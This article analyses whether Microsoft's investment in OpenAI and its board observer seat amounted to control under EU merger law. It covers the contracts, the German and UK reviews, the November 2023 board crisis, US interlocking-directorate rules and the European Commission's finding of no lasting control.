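# The European Commission's review of Microsoft's OpenAI investment and board observer seat

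## What Microsoft held in OpenAI, and when an investment counts as a merger

In January 2024 the European Commission, which enforces competition law across the European Union, said it was checking whether it could review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, as a merger. In June 2024 it announced that it could not, because Microsoft had not acquired control of OpenAI on a lasting basis. By then Microsoft had invested about $13 billion. It had received a licence to OpenAI's technology and the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power, but very little formal say in how the company was run.

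### The partnership in autumn 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research body, OpenAI, Inc. (OpenAI Nonprofit). In March 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, and Microsoft became OpenAI's partner that July. Most of the public detail about the partnership's terms comes from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which later ran its own inquiry. The CMA closed that inquiry with its decision *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), which it published with commercially sensitive passages redacted.

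Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, an undisclosed sum in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. The CMA put the total at $13 billion, which implies that the 2021 investment was about $2 billion. Each round came with two new contracts, one on joint development and commercialisation and one on investors' rights. The January 2023 development agreement runs for roughly eight years, until 2030. Investors in the for-profit company could earn no more than a set multiple of their investment, and any profit above that cap would go to OpenAI Nonprofit.

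The commercial terms were much more generous to Microsoft. OpenAI had to buy dedicated supercomputers from Microsoft, use it as the exclusive provider for all other computing, and host its models and services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Microsoft also held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, although OpenAI kept identical rights for itself. The licence excluded certain technology, including artificial general intelligence, roughly a system able to match people across most kinds of work. Each company took a share of the revenue that the other earned from the technology. OpenAI alone decided which models to develop and what research to pursue.

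Governance was a different matter. The 2023 agreement put strategic direction, management and day-to-day operation in the hands of a manager, OpenAI GP LLC, which OpenAI Nonprofit wholly owned and controlled. Investors could vote only on the sort of question that typically protects a financial investor. Microsoft had no membership interest in OpenAI Nonprofit and no right to appoint a director to its board, to the manager's or to that of the for-profit company. It had once had such a right. The 2019 and 2021 agreements let Microsoft appoint a director to OpenAI Nonprofit, Microsoft never did so, and the 2023 agreements dropped the provision. On paper, then, Microsoft's position in the boardroom became weaker at the very moment when it put in most of its money. (The CMA also mentioned one further right under the 2023 agreement, but blacked out what it was.)

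Press reports nevertheless gave Microsoft a "49% stake", and the law firm Cleary Gottlieb repeated the figure on LexBlog. Microsoft said in December 2023 that it owned no part of OpenAI and was only entitled to a share of profit distributions. The 49% referred to a share of the for-profit company's profits, up to the cap, so it is a stake only if a right to profits counts as one. The capped structure did not offer outside investors ordinary ownership, meaning shares with votes and an unlimited claim on the company's value. The contract is not public, so the percentage remains a press figure.

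### Control under the EU Merger Regulation

Whether the investment counts as a merger under EU law depends on control, which neither number settles. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2004), usually called the EU Merger Regulation, lets the Commission review what it terms concentrations. Under Article 3, as worded in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2002)711*, a concentration arises when control of a company changes on a lasting basis, either because two independent companies merge or because one acquires direct or indirect control of another through shares, assets, a contract or "any other means". Control is "the possibility of exercising decisive influence" on a company.

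Two features of this definition matter for Microsoft. First, an investor that has the power to decide has control even if it never uses that power. Second, the Commission can consider rights and contracts together, looking at the facts as well as the law, so several links may combine to give control even if none would alone.

The European Commission's *Commission Consolidated Jurisdictional Notice* (2008) gives detailed guidance on what counts as decisive influence. The simplest case is a shareholder with a majority of the votes, who can impose decisions. A minority investor can also have decisive influence if it can block important decisions, because the other shareholders must then reach agreement with it. A veto over the budget, the business plan or the appointment of senior managers normally gives its holder a share of control, because it affects the company's commercial strategy. Vetoes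 over changes to the statutes, new capital or liquidation only protect the value of the investment, so they do not give the investor a share of control.

Microsoft's voting rights, so far as the CMA described them, fall on the investor-protection side of this line.

The size of Microsoft's economic interest also does little to show control. A minority stake can sometimes confer control without any veto. The Global Legal Post's *European Union* mentions a case in which 23.93% was enough to win votes because the other shareholders were fragmented and rarely attended meetings. That reasoning doesn't carry over to OpenAI, whose investors had no vote on strategy.

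Economic dependence is the more serious remaining possibility. An older Commission notice, issued under the 1989 regulation that the present one replaced and available through Lexploria, said such dependence could produce control "in exceptional circumstances". Its example was a very important long-term supply agreement, or credit from a supplier or customer, that confers decisive influence when combined with structural links. The 2008 Notice keeps the same idea. Microsoft fits the description better than most suppliers do, because it was both OpenAI's exclusive source of cloud computing and its largest investor, under contracts with years to run.

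OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft as a supplier does not by itself mean that Microsoft determined what OpenAI did, and OpenAI kept the choice of models and research for itself. Microsoft's leverage may have been strong enough to override that choice in practice. The contracts alone cannot show whether it was. That would require evidence of how the two companies dealt with each other when their interests diverged.

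The change of control must also be lasting. The Global Legal Post notes that a fixed-term agreement can meet this requirement if the term is long enough, so an agreement of about eight years probably would. A few days of unusual leverage during a crisis would be too short, unless they had a permanent effect.

### The turnover thresholds

Even a clear acquisition of control falls under the EU Merger Regulation only if the companies are big enough. Article 1 contains two alternative sets of thresholds, which legalblog.ie's *EU Merger Control* outlines. They apply wherever the companies are based, so two American companies can meet them.

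| Turnover required | Main set, Article 1(2) | Lower set, Article 1(3) |
|---|---|---|
| All companies together, worldwide | over €5 billion | over €2.5 billion |
| Each of at least two companies, in the EU | over €250 million | over €100 million |
| All companies together, in each of at least three member states | no requirement | over €100 million |
| Each of at least two companies, in each of those three states | no requirement | over €25 million |

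A deal that meets either set of turnover thresholds still falls outside the Commission's merger review if each company makes more than two thirds of its EU turnover in the same member state. The turnover figures are from the last financial year before the deal.

If the January 2023 investment had given Microsoft control of OpenAI, Microsoft would have met every threshold that applied to it, with worldwide revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. But both sets of thresholds require at least two companies to reach the minimum sales inside the EU, and where only two companies are involved, OpenAI has to be one of them. OpenAI would therefore have needed EU sales of more than €250 million in 2022, the relevant year, or more than €100 million under the lower set.

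OpenAI was far below the lower turnover threshold. ChatGPT had come out only in November 2022, and press reports put OpenAI's worldwide revenue for that year at around $30 million, or about €28 million. Even if all of it had come from customers in the EU, OpenAI would have missed the threshold by more than two thirds. It would still have fallen short if its revenue had been three times the reported estimate.

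So the January 2023 deal probably would not have required notification in Brussels even if it had conferred control. The same is true of any transfer of control in November 2023, because the accounts for that year were still open and the test would again have used 2022 revenue. A later deal could have required notification. The CMA put OpenAI's worldwide revenue for 2024 at about $3.5 billion, so an EU share of about 8% would be enough to pass €250 million.

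Article 22 of the Regulation lets member states ask the Commission to examine a deal that falls below the thresholds. The deal must still be a concentration, however, so it still matters whether Microsoft acquired control of OpenAI.

### The German finding of November 2023

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had already examined the partnership under a law that requires less influence than EU merger rules do. It published its conclusion on 15 November 2023 as *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control*. It had not publicly announced its review, and it was apparently the first national authority to state a view on whether the partnership fell under merger control.

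German law treats an investment as a concentration if it gives the investor a "material competitive influence" on the other company, even without control. This standard is closer to the lowest level of control in UK law than to the EU's decisive influence. The Bundeskartellamt took the view that Microsoft had acquired such influence in 2019, or at the latest when the partnership deepened in 2021. On the first of its two questions, the authority therefore found a concentration under German law.

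The second question was whether Microsoft's investment met Germany's additional threshold for expensive purchases of companies that still sell little. The price must exceed €400 million, and the target must have substantial activities in Germany. The price was high enough, at least from 2021, but OpenAI's activities in Germany did not become substantial until 2023. Microsoft already had its influence by then, and a company that already has influence over another does not have to file a notification just because the other has grown.

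Microsoft would have had to notify if the existing link had become stronger in the meantime. It had just invested another $10 billion under a new set of contracts. The Bundeskartellamt looked at how the contractual and economic terms had developed and concluded that it could not assume the link had deepened in a way relevant to competition. Its press release does not explain why. The loss of the right to appoint a director would fit that conclusion, but the size of the investment is harder to reconcile with it. The outcome depended on timing, because OpenAI had too little business in Germany when Microsoft gained its influence, and by the time it had enough, that influence was, in the authority's view, no longer growing.

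In August 2026 the German government sent parliament a bill to close this gap, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Zwölften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* (2026). It would also count substantial activity that a target can be expected to take up in Germany, normally within two years. The explanatory notes cite Microsoft and OpenAI as a case that the authority had been unable to review. They add that such deals often do not have to be notified at European level because turnover is too low, no one acquires control, or both. The law firm A&O Shearman's *German Merger Control Amendments* (2026), written about an earlier draft, describes the change as seemingly subtle but potentially important for AI partnerships.

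The proposed rule probably would not have caught Microsoft's investments in OpenAI. The July 2019 investment came more than three years before ChatGPT. The March 2021 investment came twenty months before it, within the two-year horizon, but the government wants a reliable forecast rather than a theoretical possibility, and probably no one could have supplied one at the time. The bill was still before parliament on 14 October 2026, when expert witnesses disagreed about the reform (Jeglinski, 2026, *Unterschiedliche Auffassungen zur Kartellrechtsnovelle*).

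The date of the Bundeskartellamt's decision is slightly uncertain, though the date of publication is not. The title of the Bundeskartellamt's *Case summary of 15 November 2023* (2023) gives the decision date as 23 September 2023. That was a Saturday, which would be unusual for an official decision, and the press release gives no decision date to check it against.

Andreas Mundt, president of the Bundeskartellamt, said that if Microsoft increased its influence on OpenAI, the authority would have to examine again whether the companies must notify their cooperation as a merger. Because the two did not count as affiliated companies, their cooperation had to comply with the antitrust rules on restrictive agreements and abuse of dominance, which apply whether or not there is a merger. Two days after the Bundeskartellamt published its finding, OpenAI Nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's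 chief executive.

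## The November 2023 board crisis and the observer seat

The dismissal put Microsoft and OpenAI Nonprofit's board in open disagreement, which tested what Microsoft could achieve at OpenAI against the board's wishes.

### From the dismissal to a new board

At the start of November 2023, OpenAI's board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (its president) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) worked for the company, while Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo were independent. On Friday 17 November the board removed Altman as chief executive and as a director, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It also removed Brockman as a director. The CMA found that Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of the announcement. GeekWire, a technology news site that went through more than 200 court documents in early 2026, reported that Mira Murati, whom the board had chosen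 as interim chief executive, called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman.

By Saturday evening Microsoft had prepared the paperwork for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that absorbing OpenAI's team would have cost roughly $25 billion. Also on Saturday, Fortune (2023) cited a Forbes report that other investors planned to team up with Microsoft and threaten the board with lawsuits and the loss of computing resources. Threatening to cut off computing would have directly exploited OpenAI's dependence on Azure. GeekWire's account of the released messages mentions no such threat from Microsoft.

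On Sunday 19 November the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Late that night Nadella announced that Microsoft had hired Altman to lead a new AI lab. On Monday OpenAI employees threatened in a public letter to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 95 percent of staff had signed by mid-afternoon, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*.

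Early on Tuesday 21 November Scott confirmed publicly that Microsoft would hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to join. That night OpenAI announced Altman's return as chief executive and a new board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director. The changes took effect on 29 November, but Altman did not rejoin the board until March 2024.

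### An influential actor or the driver

The CMA opened its inquiry on 8 December 2023 because of these events. After reading both companies' internal documents, it concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver". The dismissal had nothing to do with Microsoft. Afterwards Microsoft dealt mainly with Altman and other senior people at OpenAI, and hardly at all with the directors. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support, but OpenAI's staff and executives organised the petition and pressured the board. Once the board had agreed in principle to take Altman back, he consulted Microsoft about the new directors. The CMA held that Microsoft's role in choosing them "was not decisive", and redacted the text that follows.

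Texts between Altman and Microsoft executives about possible directors have since come out in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who left in 2018. Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft, alleging that the non-profit mission had been abandoned. In the texts, dated 21 November 2023, Altman discussed candidates with Nadella, Scott and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* reports the candidates' names, which were concealed in earlier versions of the exhibit. The title is what Scott wrote about Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud. Nadella also objected to Bing Gordon, who had spent 14 years on Amazon's board. In testimony on 11 May 2026, Nadella acknowledged that he had opposed both because of their ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI. Neither became a director. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, joined the board in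 March 2024.

GeekWire called this "closer to a shadow veto". The description fits Greene better than Gordon, because Scott had proposed Gordon and Microsoft was only withdrawing its own idea. It does not fit Summers. Smith thought Summers "too risky", Altman asked the Microsoft executives whether they could live with the choice, and Summers got the seat. The thread does not show that the remaining directors heard Microsoft's objections, or that they would have wanted Greene.

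The messages show that Microsoft's views went through Altman, as the CMA described. The CMA's account of the timing is harder to accept, because Altman was still describing the talks that day as only "reasonably positive", and Nadella asked whether an earlier line-up was "still the plan". Microsoft was apparently discussing names while the board was still negotiating, and may have begun before that day.

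Another exchange casts further doubt on the finding that Microsoft barely spoke to the directors. According to AIChief's *Mira Murati's Deposition*, Altman texted Murati on the night of 19 to 20 November about a board configuration that D'Angelo was trying to arrange. Altman wrote that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it "doesn't work". The CMA did record a very limited number of contacts between one Microsoft executive and one director, whose names it withheld, so the two accounts may describe the same conversation. But even a single call from Microsoft's chief executive could matter a good deal to a director whose staff were about to leave for Microsoft. The evidence is Altman's own account, and he had an obvious interest in the outcome.

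ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that Nadella denied in court demanding Altman's reinstatement and said Microsoft's aim was to stabilise OpenAI. Nadella also testified that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had started the discussions about directors, and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions. Musk's lawyer pressed him on an old podcast remark about OpenAI, "we are below them, above them and around them". Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports his answer that the remark was about technology, and meant that Microsoft would still have had a position in the AI under development if OpenAI had imploded. That is a fair reading of the contracts, but it also helps explain why Microsoft's offer to OpenAI's staff was so credible.

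On 18 May 2026 the jury in Musk's case against OpenAI found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The jury therefore did not decide the separate claim that Microsoft had aided a breach of OpenAI's charitable trust, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk's side selected many of the documents now public to support its case.

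The new evidence supports the CMA on Altman's dismissal and return, but it suggests that the CMA's published account understates how closely Microsoft was involved in choosing the directors. That involvement may not amount to control. According to the court files, Microsoft had a contractual veto over changes to the company's structure, mergers or a dissolution, because it had contributed 85% of the investors' money under the 2019 agreement. Those rights protect an investment and do not cover the choice of a chief executive. In November 2023 Microsoft relied instead on an offer of jobs, which worked because the staff also wanted Altman back. The effect was lasting in the sense that the new board remained after the crisis, but Microsoft gained no power to remove its members or approve the next ones.

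### What the observer could see and do

Microsoft did gain a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board, which Altman and Taylor announced to staff on 29 November in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. The CMA dates Microsoft's right to appoint an observer to December 2023 and lists it among the changes that followed the launch of its inquiry on 8 December. Both dates can be right if OpenAI announced its intention in November and granted the formal right some days later.

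Microsoft chose Dee Templeton, its vice president for technology and research partnerships and operations, as its observer. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Picks Dee Templeton as OpenAI Board Observer* (2024) reported on 5 January that Templeton had already begun attending meetings. Reuters' *Microsoft executive Dee Templeton joins OpenAI board* (2024) explained that an observer could attend the board's meetings and see confidential information but could not vote, even on the choice of directors.

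Accounts differ on how much Microsoft wanted the seat. Microsoft later wrote that it had "accepted" the role, while Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* says that it had pushed for it. *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance* (Jones, 2023) reports that, at the height of the crisis, Nadella said that "surprises are bad" and signalled a bigger role for Microsoft in OpenAI's governance. An observer would at least have given Microsoft advance warning of another such decision.

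Under EU merger rules, a seat with neither a vote nor a veto does little to establish control, but it could still affect competition. Templeton led the team that managed Microsoft's technical partnerships, including the one with OpenAI. If OpenAI's directors discussed buying computing power from another supplier, or selling a product that competed with Microsoft's Copilot assistant, a Microsoft employee would hear it. Directors may also speak less freely, or decide differently, when their largest investor is present.

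### American rules on shared directors

Section 8 of the US Clayton Act forbids anyone to serve as a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time. A plaintiff does not have to prove harm to competition, because the law's purpose is to remove the opportunity for rivals to coordinate or exchange sensitive information.

Musk's complaint alleged two such links, Templeton and the investor Reid Hoffman. According to the complaint, Hoffman sat on both companies' boards from March 2017 to March 2023. This is consistent with the CMA's finding that Microsoft never used its early right to appoint an OpenAI director, since a Microsoft director could join OpenAI's board without Microsoft appointing them. In November 2024 Musk asked the court for an injunction against such links, among other things.

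The U.S. Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share enforcement of federal competition law, responded on 10 January 2025 with the *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025). They took no position on Musk's factual claims, but argued that an observer may count as a "director" in certain circumstances, because otherwise a company could send an observer into a meeting that Section 8 would bar it from attending. In their view, the key question is whether the company is in effect serving on its competitor's board through a representative.

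They also rejected the argument that the claim had lapsed because Hoffman and Templeton had both left. They relied on *TRW*, in which the appeals court let the claim proceed even though a director had resigned and given sworn assurances about the future. A company may also keep the confidential information it obtained, so the harm can continue after the director leaves.

This view had support from both parties. Ferguson (2025), writing for the FTC's two Republican members in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, backed the filing and objected only to a separate argument based on the FTC Act. The law firm Cadwalader, in *Board Observers Are Subject to the Antitrust Laws' Prohibition on Interlocking Directorates*, thought the FTC was unlikely to change its position under its incoming majority.

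Section 8 does not apply if either company's competing sales are below 2% of its total sales, which might have given Microsoft a defence. Microsoft's revenue in its 2024 financial year was about $245 billion, so its limit would be about $4.9 billion. Whether Microsoft sold that much in competition with OpenAI depends on which products a court would count, and the agencies did not address this. The 2026 trial concerned charitable trust and unjust enrichment, so it did not decide whether the observer seat was legal.

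### The surrender of the seat in July 2024

Microsoft gave up the seat with immediate effect in a letter to OpenAI on 9 July 2024. It wrote that it had taken the role while OpenAI was rebuilding its board, had since seen "significant progress" and no longer considered an observer necessary. According to Axios, Microsoft was confirming its decision, which suggests that the two companies had already discussed it.

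A week earlier, Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI planned to give a similar seat to Phil Schiller, an Apple executive, after the companies agreed to make ChatGPT available through Siri. *Microsoft and Apple abandon board roles at OpenAI amid increasing regulatory scrutiny* (Bass, 2024) describes Apple as dropping the plan. But it cites an OpenAI spokesperson, who said the company would have no observers once Microsoft left, so the decision may have been OpenAI's. OpenAI said it would instead meet regularly with its business partners, including Apple and Microsoft, and with some of its financial backers, among them Khosla Ventures and Thrive Capital.

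Many observers suspected that antitrust pressure was the real reason Microsoft gave up the seat. Chan (2024), in *Microsoft resigns from OpenAI board as antitrust scrutiny intensifies*, quoted Alex Haffner, a competition lawyer at Fladgate, who thought it "not hard to conclude" that scrutiny had heavily influenced the decision. The European Commission's merger question cannot have been the cause, because the Commission had closed it eleven days earlier. But its antitrust questions were still open, as were the British and American inquiries.

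The British inquiry gave Microsoft the clearest motive for giving up the seat. The CMA was examining whether Microsoft's control over OpenAI had grown since November 2023, and the observer seat was the most visible thing Microsoft had gained since then. In a submission dated 8 July 2024, cited in the CMA's decision, Microsoft argued that later events, such as OpenAI's partnership with Apple, showed OpenAI's independence. Microsoft's letter giving up the seat came the next day, which suited that argument well, although the timing could be a coincidence.

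Microsoft's explanation that the board had improved is plausible, since it had grown from three directors to eight and a repeat of November 2023 looked less likely. But that does not explain why Apple, which had never had a seat, should go without one. Antitrust caution would explain it. So would a commercial problem that had little to do with regulators, because if both companies had observers, each could have heard OpenAI's plans for the other.

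Antitrust pressure probably contributed to Microsoft's decision to give up the observer seat, but no public document proves it. Microsoft lost very little by leaving, because its agreements with OpenAI already provided for regular contact between senior decision-makers, and the new partner meetings added more. The CMA later listed the loss of the seat among the signs that Microsoft's influence had limits. This is weak evidence, because Microsoft chose to give up the seat while under CMA investigation.

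## The Commission's review and its finding of no lasting control

On 9 January 2024 the European Commission asked companies and experts how well competition was working in generative AI and virtual worlds, and gave them until 11 March to reply. In the announcement, *Commission launches calls for contributions on competition in virtual worlds* (2024), it also said it was investigating how agreements between large technology companies and AI developers affected the market, and checking whether Microsoft's investment in OpenAI "might be reviewable" as a merger.

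The review was a preliminary check of jurisdiction, not a formal merger investigation. DG COMP, the Commission department that enforces EU competition law, was examining whether Microsoft had acquired control of OpenAI. The partnership's effect on competitors did not matter at this stage. Companies normally notify the Commission of a merger, and it then has strict deadlines for deciding whether the deal would harm competition. Microsoft and OpenAI never notified theirs, so no deadline applied.

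Two days later Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, told Bloomberg TV that the Commission wanted to know the "real relationship" between the companies when it came to control, according to The Star's *Microsoft’s ‘real relationship’ with OpenAI is key EU focus* (2024). Under EU law, control depends on the facts as well as the contracts, so the board crisis of November 2023 was relevant evidence.

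### The case for a review

Ten organisations, among them the Mozilla Foundation and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, made a detailed case for a review in ARTICLE 19's *Submission to European Commission on Microsoft-OpenAI ‘partnership’ merger inquiry* (2024), dated 30 January. They argued that Microsoft already had decisive influence over OpenAI or had gained it in November 2023. They said Microsoft pressed the board hard to reinstate Altman, then offered jobs to every OpenAI employee, and so forced the directors to back down.

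The signatories combined this with more permanent links. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, appeared to have privileged access to its technology, and could learn its development plans through the board observer. They urged DG COMP to look beyond "carefully lawyered contractual terms" at how the relationship worked in practice. They also recalled that the Bundeskartellamt had promised to look again if Microsoft's influence grew, and argued that the crisis had met that condition. (They date the German decision to 25 September 2023, a Monday, which is more plausible than the Saturday in the title of the authority's own case summary.)

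The crisis is the strongest part of this argument because it is the one time outsiders could see Microsoft and OpenAI's board disagree and the board give way. Much of the rest concerns competition rather than control. An exclusive supply contract can shut out other cloud providers, and knowledge of OpenAI's plans can help Microsoft compete, but neither means that Microsoft decides what OpenAI does.

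The signatories allowed for this by arguing, as an alternative, that the partnership might be an anticompetitive agreement under Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which applies to agreements between independent companies. They wanted DG COMP to find out whether OpenAI could compete freely for its own customers and whether Microsoft was steering its research. They were also concerned that Microsoft might stop developing its own AI because it could rely on OpenAI's.

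Microsoft said publicly that the partnership had encouraged innovation and competition while "preserving independence for both companies". That statement does not address the argument about the crisis. The contracts were better evidence for Microsoft, because they gave it few formal rights.

### The outcome, in April and June 2024

On 18 April 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Commission would not open a formal investigation. *Microsoft's $13 billion deal with OpenAI falls short of a takeover* (Stolton, 2024) cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said the Commission had decided that Microsoft did not control OpenAI's direction. The Commission did not confirm this. Its spokesperson said only that it would have to find a lasting change of control before it could examine any competition concerns.

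Vestager announced the result ten weeks later, on 28 June, in a speech closing a Commission workshop on AI and virtual worlds. IEU Monitoring (2024) reproduces the speech, which covers the finding in only a few sentences. Vestager said the key question was whether Microsoft had acquired control on a lasting basis, and that "after a thorough review" the Commission had concluded it had not. *European Commission Workshop on Competition in Generative AI*, Vandenborre's summary for the law firm Skadden, reports the same result.

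Vestager gave two slightly different accounts of when the review began. In June she said that the January 2023 investment and the board crisis that led to the observer seat "made us look into the relationship". On 30 September, however, Vestager (2024) said in *Speech by EVP Margrethe Vestager at the webinar on generative AI* that DG COMP had closely examined who controlled OpenAI even before the board dismissed Altman. Both accounts can be true if officials began after the January 2023 investment and returned to the question after the crisis. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *European Union's competition boss signals fresh AI scrutiny for Microsoft-OpenAI deal*, also dates the start to 2023. If so, the Commission had been looking at the partnership for some time before it told the public, and the signatories of the January submission did not know about it.

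The date of the decision is also unclear. Bloomberg's sources described it as already made in April, but Vestager said in September that it was made "over the summer". Officials may have reached a view in the spring that Vestager approved in June. Either way, the finding did not depend on Microsoft giving up its observer seat, which happened later.

### No published reasons

The Commission has published no reasoned decision. The closest thing to one is a sentence in *Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds*, a policy brief by three DG COMP officials (Kowalski, Volpin and Zombori, September 2024). It states that it "was preliminarily concluded" that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control, even after Altman's dismissal and return and the grant of the observer seat. The brief cites no decision or case number for this conclusion, although it gives both for several other mergers. It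 also carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's official position.

"Preliminarily" is weaker than Vestager's language. News reports also varied, and Malay Mail (2024) called the review a "preliminary examination" in the same article that quoted Vestager calling it thorough. Officials can examine a preliminary question thoroughly, so the words are compatible, but they don't show how much evidence DG COMP collected or whether it read internal documents, as the CMA did.

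The Commission issued no decision because nobody had notified it of the deal. The EU Merger Regulation requires a decision only when the Commission finds that a notified deal falls outside the Regulation. Without a decision, critics had nothing obvious to challenge in court. The Commission could still return to the question if the relationship changed.

### A reconstruction of the reasoning

Outsiders can only reconstruct the Commission's most likely reasoning from the EU control test and the public facts. The Commission may have seen contract terms that they have not, including the right under the 2023 agreement that the CMA redacted.

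SiliconANGLE (2024) put Microsoft's reported share of OpenAI's profits at 75% until Microsoft had recovered its investment, but that share gave it no vote on OpenAI's strategy.

Microsoft's known vetoes do not establish control either, because they only protected its investment. The crisis is evidence that Microsoft had no veto over the choice of chief executive.

The observer seat gave Microsoft more information but no power to make decisions. It could have strengthened any other leverage Microsoft had, because learning of a plan early would have given the company more time to resist it. But this would have amounted to control only if Microsoft also had a way to make its resistance effective.

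The strongest argument that Microsoft controlled OpenAI was OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's computing, since Commission guidance accepts that such dependence can amount to control in exceptional cases. After November 2023, OpenAI's directors also knew that most of their staff had been ready to leave for Microsoft. Directors in that position might avoid any plan that Microsoft would dislike, even if Microsoft never objected. Because unused power can still count as control, the absence of open orders from Microsoft would not rule out control.

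This argument could still fail, mainly because the power to harm a company is not the same as the power to run it. Microsoft could probably have done OpenAI great damage by withholding computing capacity, if its contracts allowed that, but doing so would have damaged its own investment and the products it had built on OpenAI's models. To show control, the Commission would have needed evidence that OpenAI gave up or changed important plans to suit Microsoft. The public evidence partly suggests otherwise, since OpenAI agreed in June 2024 to supply ChatGPT to Apple.

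Microsoft's leverage in November 2023 also depended on OpenAI's employees, who wanted Altman back. Microsoft could offer them jobs again in a later dispute, but it had no right to their support, so it is difficult to treat the episode as control "on a lasting basis".

In September Vestager said that as long as OpenAI stayed independent and could enter into other partnerships, Microsoft's investments were not a structural change in the market that called for merger review. OpenAI's agreement with Apple fits that description. The exclusive cloud contract with Microsoft fits it less well, because it kept OpenAI from choosing another partner for computing power, which it needed most.

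The Commission did treat Microsoft's deal with Inflection, another AI developer, as a concentration, although Microsoft did not buy the company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive and almost all its staff, and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Kowalski and colleagues explain that the Commission considered this a concentration because Microsoft had obtained everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in AI models and chatbots. Inflection had also announced that it would focus on a different business.

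Microsoft had been prepared to do something similar with OpenAI four months earlier. It already had a licence, and most of the staff had threatened to join it. If they had moved, the Commission would have had a good argument that the core of OpenAI's business had passed to Microsoft. Because Altman returned, the staff and the business stayed at OpenAI. Microsoft could perhaps repeat the threat, but that is much weaker evidence of control than an actual transfer.

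On the public facts, then, the Commission's finding was probably correct. The argument from dependence was nevertheless serious enough to deserve a published answer.

### The antitrust questions

The Commission continued to examine the contracts after its finding on control. In March 2024 it had sent formal information requests under the antitrust rules to several large technology companies, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and TikTok. Vestager said in June that officials had read the replies and were sending a further request about Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, to find out whether "certain exclusivity clauses" could harm competitors. According to *The EU plans to grill Microsoft rivals about the $13 billion* (Stolton, 2024), the questions would go to Microsoft's rivals. Microsoft welcomed the finding on control and said it was ready to answer any further questions.

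An antitrust case would not have required the Commission to show that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, or that either company met the turnover thresholds. Such a case can end in an order to change a contract and a fine of up to 10% of a company's revenue. But the Commission would have had to show that the clauses restricted competition or that Microsoft was abusing a dominant position.

Kowalski and colleagues list the risk that a large company will reserve its computing infrastructure for one AI developer, leaving too little for others. The exclusivity in Microsoft's contract worked mainly in the other direction, by requiring OpenAI to buy from Microsoft. This would more directly harm other cloud providers, which could not compete for a very large customer or host its models.

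Microsoft would have had a reasonable defence. Kowalski and colleagues accept that a partnership can benefit consumers if it combines skills and assets to create a product that would not otherwise exist. Microsoft could have argued that it would not have built such expensive supercomputers without a guaranteed customer. The Commission could have replied that this might justify some years of exclusivity, but not necessarily over all of OpenAI's computing until 2030.

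Teresa Ribera succeeded Vestager in December 2024. By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced a formal case on the clauses, a decision to drop the matter, or any result from the monitoring of the partnership that Vestager promised. The Commission does not have to announce that it has stopped asking preliminary questions, so its silence does not mean that it found the clauses lawful. Since it asked these questions, the companies have loosened the exclusivity themselves, which may have made a case less urgent.

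The Commission has acted elsewhere in AI and cloud computing. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, it ordered Meta to let rival AI assistants use WhatsApp on their earlier terms while it investigates, and it published the full decision. So readers can check how it answered Meta's arguments, which they cannot do for its review of Microsoft and OpenAI.

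In June 2026 the Commission also took the view that Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services should count as "gatekeepers", as EUbusiness' *Microsoft, Amazon Cloud face new scrutiny under EU internet rules* (2026) reports. Gatekeepers are very large platforms that have special duties under the EU's Digital Markets Act. Euronews' *Brussels tightens rules on US cloud providers in tech sovereignty push* (2026) links this step to a wider effort to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. The step concerns Microsoft's cloud business in general and does not resolve the questions about OpenAI.

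### Deals below the turnover thresholds

Vestager's September speech also discussed acquisitions that do give a company control, but of a business with too little turnover for EU review. From 2021 the Commission had encouraged member states to refer such deals to it under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, even if they had no power to review the deals under their own law. On 3 September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission could not accept referrals from states without that power. The case concerned the purchase of GRAIL, a developer of cancer tests, by Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines.

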